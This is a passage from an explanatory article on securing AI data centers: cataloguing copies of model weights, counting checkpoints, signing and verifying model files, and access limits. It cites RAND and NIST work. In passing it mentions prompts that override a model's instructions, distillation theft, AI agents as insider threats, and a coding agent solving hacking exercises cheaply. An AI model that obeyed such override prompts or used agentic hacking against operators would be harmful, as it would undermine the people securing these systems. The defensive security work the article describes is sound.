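# Operator controls for AI data centers: cataloguing model weights, checking accelerators and restricting access

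## What does an AI data center contain, and what could an attacker do there?

An AI data center houses computers for training and running artificial intelligence models. The most valuable things inside are the files of model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model works and that make up most of a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate RAND used, running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The files total a few terabytes, and an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second line can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours.

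The operator is whoever runs the machines, which may be an AI developer, a cloud company or a hosting company. The model owner is the company whose weights are on the machines, and it may also be the operator. Fences and guards matter here as at any site, but the controls for the machines themselves mainly involve knowing where every copy of a model is, checking that files and devices are what they should be, and restricting who and what can reach them.

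### One model's path through four zones

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide a site into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. They borrowed the scheme from scientific supercomputers. Their draft, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in July 2026, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, although it lists supply chain attacks among the threats.

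Models are trained in the computing zone, which holds racks of servers packed with accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large model needs many accelerators at once, so fast links join those within a rack and a second high-speed network joins the racks. The working copy of the weights sits in memory packaged with the chips. Guo and Tomlinson write that at this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Training software therefore saves the model's state at intervals so that work can resume after a failure. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, is also a portable copy of the model at that moment. A thirty-day run that saves once an hour writes 720 checkpoints, which accumulate unless someone arranges to delete the old ones.

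Checkpoints go to the data storage zone, which has several layers, from fast disks inside the servers to shared file systems to object storage. Object storage is a very large and fairly cheap pool that supports two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. By the time training ends, the zone may hold many other files alongside the finished weights: earlier checkpoints, backups, versions trained further for a particular customer, and compressed versions that cost less to run.

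To serve the model to users, the operator loads the weights from storage back into accelerators. Requests arrive through the access zone, where an AI gateway checks each user's identity, limits their usage, filters inputs and outputs, and passes each request to a server. Other machines in the access zone, called data transfer nodes, move bulk data in and out of the site. They are an obvious route for stealing terabytes of data, and Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security sites can cap their transfer rate.

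Administrators run all of this from the management zone, which contains the software that assigns jobs to machines, the system of user accounts, and the monitoring and logs. A separate network connects it to the baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server, a small separate computer on the main board. An administrator can use the BMC to cut the power, change how the server starts up or install new firmware, whatever state the operating system is in. Firmware is the low-level software that a device stores for itself and runs before and beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. An intruder in the management zone may be able to control every machine that holds model weights, even if the zone itself holds none.

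### Theft, tampering and loss of service

Guo and Tomlinson group the dangers into fourteen categories. Some are burdens on the defender more than attacks, such as scale, the demands of regulators and auditors, and an attack surface that grows as new hardware and AI-assisted attackers arrive. The others lead to one or more of three harms. Distinguishing these harms matters because a control that works against one may do nothing about another.

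Theft of model weights is the hardest attack to undo, because no one can recall a copy once it has spread. The owner may not even notice the theft, since the original stays in place. By 2024 RAND could cite at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently. Insiders such as employees, contractors and administrators can abuse their legitimate access, and Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents as insiders too because they act autonomously. An outside customer might break out of the virtual machine or container that separates one customer's work from another's, or read data left by the previous job if the operator did not clear the accelerator's memory. When developers train one model across several data centers, an attacker can also intercept traffic between the sites.

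An attacker can also steal a model's abilities without taking any files. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model many questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Encrypting the weights or counting the copies does not prevent this, so the operator has to catch it at the gateway by logging requests and answers and looking for suspicious patterns.

Tampering means changing a model, its data or its hardware so that the system no longer does what its owner thinks it does. It often starts outside the data center. In December 2022 attackers inserted a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and in 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on the public repositories Hugging Face and GitHub. Attackers can also poison training data, plant firmware, or send a deployed model prompts that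 override its instructions. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which a Rowhammer attack on GPU memory badly reduced a model's accuracy. Rowhammer accesses memory cells in a way that flips bits in neighboring ones.

Some defective chips pass factory tests and then return incorrect arithmetic without raising an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. The damage can look much like sabotage, so an operator who finds that a result has changed may not know whether an attacker or a faulty chip caused it.

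Loss of service is the most familiar harm. Attackers can flood a model with requests that take unusually long to compute, cut off data that a training run needs in real time, or attack power and cooling. Defenses against theft sometimes make this harm more likely. For example, an operator who encrypts a checkpoint and loses the key can no longer use the checkpoint. Conversely, spare checkpoints protect a training run against broken hardware but give thieves more copies to steal.

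### Three parties with reasons to distrust each other

Many data centers serve several customers, or tenants, on the same machines. Suppose a hospital uses an AI developer's model, which runs in a cloud company's data center. The hospital wants to keep its patients' records private from both the developer and the cloud company. The developer wants to protect its weights, including from the cloud company's administrators, who control the machines. The cloud company has to run other people's code without being sure that it is harmless. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among tenants, model owners and operators.

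If the operator checks its own servers and keeps the results to itself, the developer and the hospital can only take its word for what it found. They need evidence they can examine themselves, even from an honest operator, because an intruder may have taken over the operator's systems. One technical response is confidential computing, which runs a workload in isolated, encrypted memory that the host's administrators cannot read. The problem is smaller when a developer runs its own data center, because the operator and the model owner are then the same company, but users still have to trust that company with their data, and the company still has to guard against its own staff.

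### Digests, signatures, keys and roots of trust

Most evidence of this kind relies on a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the digest is always 64 characters long, whether the file is one word or a terabyte. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so an operator can compare two large checkpoints by comparing their digests. The check is weak if the correct digest is stored beside the file, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the digest too.

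A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to turn a digest into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. If the model owner signs the digest of "hello", an intruder who changes the file to "Hello" can compute the new digest but cannot sign it without the owner's private key. The signature shows who signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but not that it was sound to begin with. The signature is useless if the private key leaks.

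An encryption key is a secret number that software uses to scramble data and to restore it. Encryption lets an operator guard a small key instead of a large file, which is usually an improvement. But the accelerator has to work on the weights in readable form, so they must be decrypted at some point. Much of the difficulty in protecting a model during use comes from this decryption.

All of these checks run on machines that an attacker may have altered. A root of trust is a protected part of a chip that holds the device's secret keys and starts the chain of checks. At power-on, it verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to run that firmware if the signature is wrong. That firmware verifies the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a root of trust against attacks on firmware. No earlier step checks the root of trust itself,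 so a flaw in it undermines everything that depends on it.

### How strong an attacker?

How much protection an operator needs depends on who might attack. The most widely used classification, from RAND's 2024 report, sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same attacker classes to the protection of research ideas.

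| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and far better access | Up to $1 million |
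| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | About 100 specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | About 1,000 specialists, several years, with infrastructure built over decades | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels first account for disgruntled employees at SL3. A company that meets only SL2 has made no provision for them, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It presented its lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

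The report also counts 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states. Strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one vector that works.

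RAND's security levels cover theft but not tampering or loss of service, so a site could reach SL4 and still be easy to sabotage. The levels also rest on expert judgment from interviews with about thirty people, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

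The attacker classes are also dated, because they measure strength in people and dollars. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every challenge in a set of hacking exercises with simple prompts and almost no supervision. Each took less than an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. Human participants had previously struggled with the same challenges even with AI assistance, and had almost never solved the harder ones. A defended data center is much harder to attack than a practice challenge, but the $1,000 that defines an amateur in the table now buys considerably more skill than it did in 2024.

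### What makes a control measurable

No outsider can check the claim "all our checkpoints are protected", and the operator probably can't either. A control becomes measurable, and can be shown to fail, when the operator states a population (the things the control applies to), a test and a pass mark. For example, the population could be every file over one gigabyte in the data storage zone. The test would be to compute each file's digest and look it up in the catalogue (the operator's record of every model file and its copies). The pass mark could be a match for 99.9 percent of files within a day of their creation. These figures are only illustrative.

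RAND's security levels are only partly quantitative. They describe each attacker in numbers, but SL1 to SL4 call for a system that can "likely" thwart that attacker, and SL5 for one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. "Likely" could mean stopping 60% of attacks or 99%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, argues that the word needs a probability before the levels count as fully quantitative.

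The population of copies to test is the easiest of these to get wrong. An operator can test every copy of a model that it knows about, pass, and still lose the weights through a copy that an engineer made for an experiment and forgot. RAND's 38 attack vectors include extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

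## What should a catalogue of model weights record, and how is it kept complete?

Many organizations that work with AI models already keep a list of them. *Model inventory management*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a typical list, whose entries can hold a model's version, training metrics, owner and approval status. *Model registry, versioning, traceability and reproducibility* (Lahouel, 2025) presents a plan for a central registry at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The registry would keep records automatically and trace each published model to the training run that produced it, for collections of 1,000 to more than 10,000 models. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, keeps a much simpler list, tracking model weights in a text file.

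These lists help people find the right version of a model. They are less useful against theft, because a thief needs only one copy and an entry doesn't show whether there is one or three hundred. A security catalogue has to record how many copies exist and where each one is. According to the security association ASIS International, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a registry, covering every device and location that stores model parameters.

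Older standards are less directly useful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used ones and found that they do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. One of them, NIST's SP 800-53, includes a general control called Information Location, under which an organization documents where it keeps the information it has designated as important. An operator can therefore fit a catalogue into an existing security program, but it first has to decide which information to designate. The safest choice is to include every model artifact, meaning any stored file that embodies or derives from a model.

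### One entry, field by field

The entry below is for an imaginary model called Larch, which has one trillion parameters, or individual weights. The artifact is a checkpoint from day 37 of its training, on a cloud company's machines.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact identifier | larch-base-day37 | A permanent name that the operator never reuses, even after deletion |
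| Digest | SHA-256 of a manifest listing 4,096 files and their digests | Recognizing exact copies under other names |
| Parent model | larch-base-day36 | Tracing everything that descends from a stolen or poisoned artifact |
| Format and size | Full training checkpoint, 14 TB | Telling scanning software what to look for |
| Sensitivity class | Highest (unreleased model) | Deciding which rules apply |
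| Owner | Larch's developer; contact: head of training | Knowing whom to ask and whom to warn |
| Storage locations and devices | Copy 1: object storage, Site A, cluster 3. Copy 2: object storage, Site B, cluster 1. Copy 3: backup system, Site B. Copy 4: local disks of servers 210 to 273 | Finding every copy, down to the physical drives |
| Encryption key identifier | Key 5521 for copies 1, 2 and 4; key 5522 for copy 3 | Knowing which key opens which copy, without holding the key itself |
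| Permitted environments | Training and evaluation at Site A; storage only at Site B | Spotting a copy in the wrong place |
| Approvals | Two named people approved the Site B copies on March 9, 2026 | Separating intended copies from unexplained ones |
| Retention date | September 1, 2026 | Making deletion the default |
| Proof of deletion | Copy 4: deletion log of March 10, clean scan of March 11. Copies 1 to 3: none yet | Closing the record of each copy separately |

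The digest identifies only exact copies. Converting the checkpoint to another format or splitting it into files of a different size changes every digest, even though the model is the same. The parent field partly compensates for this if someone fills it in when making a new version. A new version should inherit its parent's sensitivity class until someone with authority lowers it. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, so a copy a quarter of the original size may be nearly as dangerous to lose.

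Proof of deletion is the least reliable field in the catalogue. A log can show that a storage system carried out a delete command, but not that nobody copied the file beforehand. Deleted data can also remain on a drive, which is why RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of basic measures for AI systems, includes chain-of-custody tracking and destruction of decommissioned hardware. The same list recommends immutable backups, which nobody can alter. These protect well against tampering, but they conflict with the retention date of any checkpoint stored in them. A common solution is to encrypt each artifact with its own key and destroy the key on that date. The remaining copies are then unreadable, unless someone kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the file.

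### How many copies one training run leaves

At two bytes per parameter, Larch's weights take up 2 TB. A checkpoint that lets training resume is much larger because it also includes the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter. Such a checkpoint commonly stores a two-byte working value, a more precise four-byte value and two four-byte running averages for every parameter. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB.

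Suppose that training takes 60 days and the software saves a checkpoint every hour, or 1,440 in total. The operator keeps the last 24 hourly checkpoints and one for each day, which leaves 84 if the daily ones are separate files. The storage system keeps three copies of each in case hardware fails or a site is lost. That makes 252 copies, about 3.5 million gigabytes, from one successful run that followed its retention policy exactly.

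Deletions can also cause errors. Over the two months, the software has to delete 1,416 hourly checkpoints, each stored three times, or 4,248 copies in total. If 1% of these deletions fail unnoticed, about 42 extra copies remain. An operator who calculated the number of copies from the policy without checking the disks would miss them.

A thief could leave behind 12 of the 14 TB, because the optimizer state is useless for running the model. Four-bit compression would shrink the remaining 2 TB to 500 GB, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum. RAND adds that in some model designs, even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND is discussing limits on outgoing data, but the point applies equally to searches. A scan only for files over a terabyte would miss the copies that are easiest to steal.

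The easiest improvement is probably to keep fewer checkpoints. Keeping one per week instead of one per day would leave 32 checkpoints and 96 copies. But researchers would find it harder to study how an ability developed during training, or to go back to the day before a batch of bad data.

### Finding the copies nobody listed

The best time to record a copy is when software makes it. An operator can add a short piece of code, called a hook, to the function that saves checkpoints. The hook sends each new file's digest, size and location to the catalogue. Guo and Tomlinson argue for automated logging at every point where data moves, because AI systems change too quickly for an auditor's occasional snapshot to stay accurate. They also warn that the logging must not slow down the computation. A logging failure should not be able to stop the computation either. If the training software had to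 wait for the catalogue before saving, a catalogue outage could lose hours of work. It is safer to save the checkpoint, queue the record and raise an alarm if the record has not arrived within, say, an hour.

Hooks in the serving software record two more kinds of copy. The first is the cache that servers often keep on their local disks so that they can restart without fetching terabytes over the network. These files can outlast the service they were made for. The second is the working copy in accelerator memory. With 192 GB of memory per accelerator, Larch's 2 TB would need at least 11 accelerators, and a busy service might run a hundred such groups. These copies vanish when the power goes off, so the catalogue only has to record which job loaded the model, on which machines and for how long. But when a program crashes, the system may save its memory to disk for debugging, which can turn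 a temporary copy into a permanent file.

Hooks miss the many copies of weights that bypass them. According to *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, from Harbor, an open-source project for distributing packaged software, people often download weights with improvised scripts, copy them by hand between storage areas or share them on unsecured file systems. To find these copies, the operator needs a storage scan, in which a program searches every disk and storage area and compares what it finds with the catalogue.

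At two gigabytes per second, a single process would need about 20 days to compute digests for the 252 copies above. A hundred processes could finish in about five hours if the disks could read fast enough. Scanning software can avoid most of this work by checking file sizes and headers first. Common formats for weights include a list of the model's internal arrays and their dimensions. A version of Larch that someone has trained further will have a new digest but normally the same list. Compressing the weights to fewer bits changes more of the file, but the number and shape of the layers are usually still enough to recognize the model.

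An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model for a particular task. Adapters are harder to spot because they may take up only a few hundred megabytes. An adapter is useless without the base model, but it can reveal what a customer is working on, and it may have been trained on sensitive data. The operator should detect adapters with a hook in the fine-tuning software, because any size threshold low enough to include them will also include many unrelated files.

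Backups need a different approach because many never appear as ordinary files. Storage systems take snapshots on a schedule, so a checkpoint that an engineer deleted on Monday may remain in Sunday's snapshot for months. To find these copies, the operator has to query the storage and backup software and check the records of any offline tapes. A scan cannot identify what an encrypted archive contains. The scanning software can only flag a large file that matches nothing in the catalogue, and then someone has to ask its owner what it is.

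If someone copies the weights to a machine that the operator does not scan, the storage system they came from may still hold evidence of the copy. Making a full copy means reading the full file, so the system's read logs should show which account read 2 TB and when. The operator can compare these reads with the jobs that were supposed to load the model and seek an explanation for any large read with no matching job. This works poorly against a patient insider who reads a small part each day, unless the software adds up each account's reads over weeks.

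An operator mostly cannot track copies of model weights held by its partners. Guo and Tomlinson note that a data center may share models with outside parties, and they consider logging at the data transfer nodes essential. Network records show how much data went to which address, so the operator can use them to confirm that a model left the site, but not to count the copies the partner made afterwards. To track those copies, the operator depends on a contract that requires the partner to keep its own catalogue and share the relevant entries.

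None of these methods is good enough alone, and much of their value comes from comparing their results. If the read logs show 12 servers loading a model but the hooks recorded only 11, someone should look for the server the hooks missed. Estimating how many copies all the methods missed is a separate statistical problem that belongs with the measurement of controls.

### Keeping weights in fewer places

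An operator can also make the search easier by limiting where weights may be stored. RAND calls centralizing copies on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other security measures. Its advice gets stricter as the attacker becomes more capable. At security level 2 (SL2), weights should be kept on servers, never on laptops. Researchers may still make untracked copies, but every copy must meet the same security requirements, and the organization must either block copies that don't or search for them regularly.

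At SL3, RAND would keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees could no longer copy them freely. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve each new full copy and agree in advance how many copies there will be. Centralizing the weights this way would greatly improve the catalogue, and would probably do more for its completeness than a better scanner. Each copy would be entered before it was made, and any large model file outside the approved locations would be immediately suspicious.

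The burden of RAND's SL3 rules falls mostly on researchers. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows do not satisfy the rules, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. This software needs to read all of the weights directly, and anyone who can read them all can copy them. Researchers would instead have to use restricted interfaces or isolated rooms, both of which slow down work that depends on trying things quickly.

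*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, takes centralizing furthest. It would let only systems inside "Weight Enclaves" access the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, within a network that has no outside connection. Researchers could not edit and rerun code interactively inside an enclave, and someone would have to test and sign each new version before it entered. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and they have asked for ideas on how to avoid that. So far the draft covers which software may run beside the weights in more detail than how to keep count of the copies.

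### Why a bill of materials does not locate copies

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, users can tell whether they are affected. Several organizations have extended the idea to AI, and an operator might hope to use such a document as a catalogue of model weights too.

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit software security group, and the standards body Ecma International has ratified it as ECMA-424. It treats a model as a component with a version, digests, a license and ancestors, and can attach a model card that describes the architecture, training data, performance and known limits. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* explains how to apply the format to machine learning, including details such as tokenizers (which split text into pieces for the model) and prompt templates.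 SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Its version 3.0, released in 2024, added separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for the type of model, how the developer trained it, its energy consumption and an assessment of its safety risk.

American government guidance has mostly covered software in general. In 2021 the Commerce Department published the minimum information that a list of software components should include: the supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependencies, author of the list and time of writing. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding digests and licenses, among other things. A digest would help an operator recognize a model file, but the other fields still describe what a product contains.

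All of this describes a model as a product and doesn't record where its copies are stored, so all three copies of a Larch checkpoint would have an identical bill of materials. SPDX has a field for a download location, but that is where users can obtain a component. CycloneDX comes closer, with an optional field for the places where scanning software found one. An operator could use it to store the results of a search, but would still have to do the search and repeat it whenever something changed.

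A bill of materials is still worth keeping beside the catalogue. Operators can use it to fill in the parent and format fields and to identify which models to withdraw if a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples. But a detailed one may reveal how the developer trained the model, so operators should not share the full version with everyone who needs to know where the files are.

### Is the catalogue a map for thieves?

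A complete catalogue records where every copy of the weights is, which key opens it and who can approve a transfer. An intruder who stole the catalogue could go straight to the least protected copy without the slow work of exploring the network. An operator might therefore conclude that it is safer not to keep one.

A catalogue could help an intruder find the weights, but leaving copies unlisted protects them less than it might seem. An intruder with broad access can run the same scans as the operator, and files of several hundred gigabytes are hard to hide. The lack of a list also hurts the operator more, because the operator has to find every copy and the intruder needs only one. Centralizing the weights makes the catalogue less useful to an attacker, who would learn little from the names of, say, three heavily guarded locations.

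To limit the damage if it is stolen, the catalogue should contain identifiers for encryption keys but never the keys themselves. Most staff need to see only the entries for their own projects, and exporting the whole list could require two people. At SL4, RAND advises treating details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive, storing the documents securely and discussing them only in secure places. That advice clearly covers a catalogue of copies.

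RAND also suggests decoys at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use. Opening the file sets off an alarm. A few decoy entries in the catalogue could lead a thief to these files. However, RAND reports that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

An intruder who can change the catalogue is more dangerous than one who can only read it. The intruder could add an entry with a forged approval to make a stolen copy look legitimate, and no later scan would flag it. The operator should therefore record every change in a log that administrators can add to but not edit, on a system that the catalogue's administrators do not control. With these precautions, the benefits of having a catalogue far outweigh the drawbacks.

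### Knowledge that does not sit in files

A catalogue works for weights because they are large files in definite places. AI companies also have secret techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These insights are very valuable. Improvements in algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals a better training method can use it in every model they train afterwards, if they have the computers and engineers, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

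Insights are hard to catalogue because one insight can exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in the source code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so deleting the document leaves the other two. Size is a rough guide to the importance of weights, but not of insights. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is compact enough to pass on this way.

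Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization instead, dividing knowledge into parts and limiting who learns each one. Their measures, like RAND's for weights, come in five levels. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of authorized people, and requires labels and tracking for documents. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

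A company can catalogue its sensitive documents, its code repositories and the members of each compartment, but it cannot list every conversation, and it may not notice when its own software breaches a boundary between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material from compartments they have no permission to enter.

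Strict compartments also have a different drawback from centralizing weights. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, and the strictest compartments prevent this. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were needed and had serious drawbacks, but disagreed about when the protection was worth it. Some insights stay valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because a competitor discovers the same thing independently.

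## How can an operator show that a model file has not been changed?

The digests in the catalogue reveal a changed file only if nobody has changed the catalogue too, so a model owner or customer needs digests signed with a key that neither the operator nor an intruder holds. A single command can sign one small file, but a large model is harder to sign because it consists of thousands of files, takes a long time to read, and passes through several systems between training and use.

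### Signing thousands of files together

Suppose Larch's developer wants to sign the checkpoint from day 37, which consists of 4,096 files of about 3.4 GB each.

1. The signing program computes a digest of every file, including small ones such as the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest, in a fixed order so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
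3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
4. It records the signature in a log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone quietly alter or delete old ones.
5. Before a server loads the model, a checking program verifies the signature on the manifest, computes all the digests again and compares them. If any digest differs or a file is missing, the server refuses to load the model.

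The developer could instead sign each file separately, but then an intruder could replace one file with its counterpart from day 36. The replacement would also have a genuine signature, so the model would pass every check even though nobody had trained that combination of files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signed manifest for the whole model.

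Added files can be as dangerous as altered ones, for example if the loading software runs any Python code it finds beside the weights. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the notes for a widely used open-source signing tool, the tool has an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. Operators should leave it off in production.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed the standard format for these signatures through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). They describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The signature format works with any model format and several kinds of key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is a free program that creates and checks these signatures.

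### How long it takes to check terabytes

SHA-256 has to process data in order because each step depends on the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the digest of a single file. They can work on different files at once, and a signing program can also split a very large file into pieces and list a digest for each. Sigstore's tool uses 1 GB pieces by default.

The estimates below assume that one process computes digests at 2 GB per second and that one fast drive can supply 7 GB per second.

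| Arrangement | Larch's weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| One process | 17 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Four processes sharing one drive | 5 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 16 servers, each with four processes and its own drive | 18 seconds | 2 minutes |

In an early benchmark on a machine with 48 virtual processors, Sigstore signed a 14 GB model in 12.2 seconds without parallel processing and 2.1 seconds with it. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. Each figure comes from a single run, but parallel processing should help more on a machine with more processors.

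For hourly checkpoints, computing the digests while saving adds the least work. If 256 servers each write an equal share of the 14 TB, each processes about 55 GB, which takes less than half a minute. A server can also compute digests while it loads a model, since it has to read every byte anyway.

### Who holds the signing key?

In key-based signing, the model owner uses the same private key for a long time. An owner who rents machines should not share the key with the cloud company, which could otherwise alter a model and sign it again. Sigstore's tool can also use a key held in a dedicated hardware device. An intruder then can't copy the key, but may still be able to request signatures while inside the system.

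If the owner loses the private key, the old signatures still work, because checking them requires only the public key, and the owner can create a new key for future models. A leaked key is much worse, because the thief can sign altered models. The owner then has to revoke the key by telling everyone to stop accepting it, including operators whose machines have no internet connection. Revocation also puts the owner's genuine signatures in doubt, unless a trusted timestamp shows that they are older than the leak. The owner has to compare any model without such a timestamp with a known good copy and sign it again.

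Identity-based signing avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which a training job uses its existing login to prove its identity to a certificate authority, then receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Anyone checking the signature looks for the identity of Larch's training job instead of a particular key. The signature stays valid after the certificate expires because the log records when the job signed the model.

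The login system is then the weak point, because an attacker who takes over the training job's account can get a genuine certificate. The log helps only if someone reads it, and Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected entries under their own identity. The log also makes it harder to give one customer an altered model, because everyone could see the extra signature.

A public log can reveal who signed a file and when, which the owner of an unreleased model may want to keep secret. Sigstore's tool therefore also works with private logs. Whoever runs a private log could show different versions of it to different people, so the model owner should keep an independent copy and compare it with the log.

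Replacing keys and certificates can itself cause an outage. The *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of Red Hat's private signing service report that after a customer replaced the certificates used for timestamps, a common checking tool could no longer verify signed timestamps. Red Hat had no workaround. An operator should rehearse a key change on test machines before a leaked key forces one in production.

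### Who signs and who checks in 2026?

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype from Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. Authors have nothing extra to do, but the signature cannot reveal changes made before the upload. NVIDIA's signatures have a similar limitation, because the company signs just before publishing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release.

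Far fewer organizations seem to check signatures. NVIDIA's software for running models compares downloaded files with their checksums (digests or similar fingerprints) automatically. But customers have to check the signature themselves, by downloading it and the certificate and running a separate program (NVIDIA, *Model Signature Verification*). In the conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) say that AI models are "almost never" signed and verified, unlike ordinary software packages on the same machines.

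The checking software is also new. Version 1.0 of Sigstore's command-line program had a bug that made it report success when verification failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but an operator who had tested only genuine models would not have noticed it. A good test, repeated regularly, is to change one byte of a model and confirm that the server refuses to load it.

### Where the check has to happen

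Google (2025) recommends checking a model when someone uploads it to a model store, selects it for deployment, or uses it in another training run. The Coalition for Secure AI adds a check immediately before loading. Any one of these checks can miss some changes if used alone.

Suppose the operator checks Larch only in storage, every Sunday. If an intruder alters a file on Monday, servers may load the altered file for six days before the next check. Checking only at promotion to production, when the operator approves a model for real users, has a similar weakness, because an intruder can alter the copy in a server's local cache months later.

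A check at load time catches both of these changes and is the most important of the three, but it may find the damage too late. If a backup was corrupted in March and the operator discovers this during an emergency restart in September, the retention policy may already have deleted the last good copy. A load-time check on production servers also does not protect a training run that resumes from an altered checkpoint. The operator should therefore verify checkpoints before resuming from them, and scan storage often enough to replace a damaged copy while a good one still exists.

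A load-time check can still miss a change if one program verifies the files and another then reads them again from disk, because an intruder can swap a file in between. Computing the digests from the same bytes that go into memory prevents this. Guarding against changes to the weights in accelerator memory after loading requires hardware protections. If an intruder controls the server, the checking program may report false results, so outsiders also need evidence about the machine itself.

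Operators also have to make the check compulsory. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, software that many operators use to assign work to machines. The add-on runs a checking program before each job that has a particular label, and the job does not start if the check fails. Anyone who leaves out the label avoids the check. Ayushi and Sharma combine the add-on with a separate rule that blocks jobs using unsigned models. In August 2026, Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026) still listed the company's version of the add-on as a technology preview, a category that Red Hat does not recommend for production.

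### Files that run code when opened

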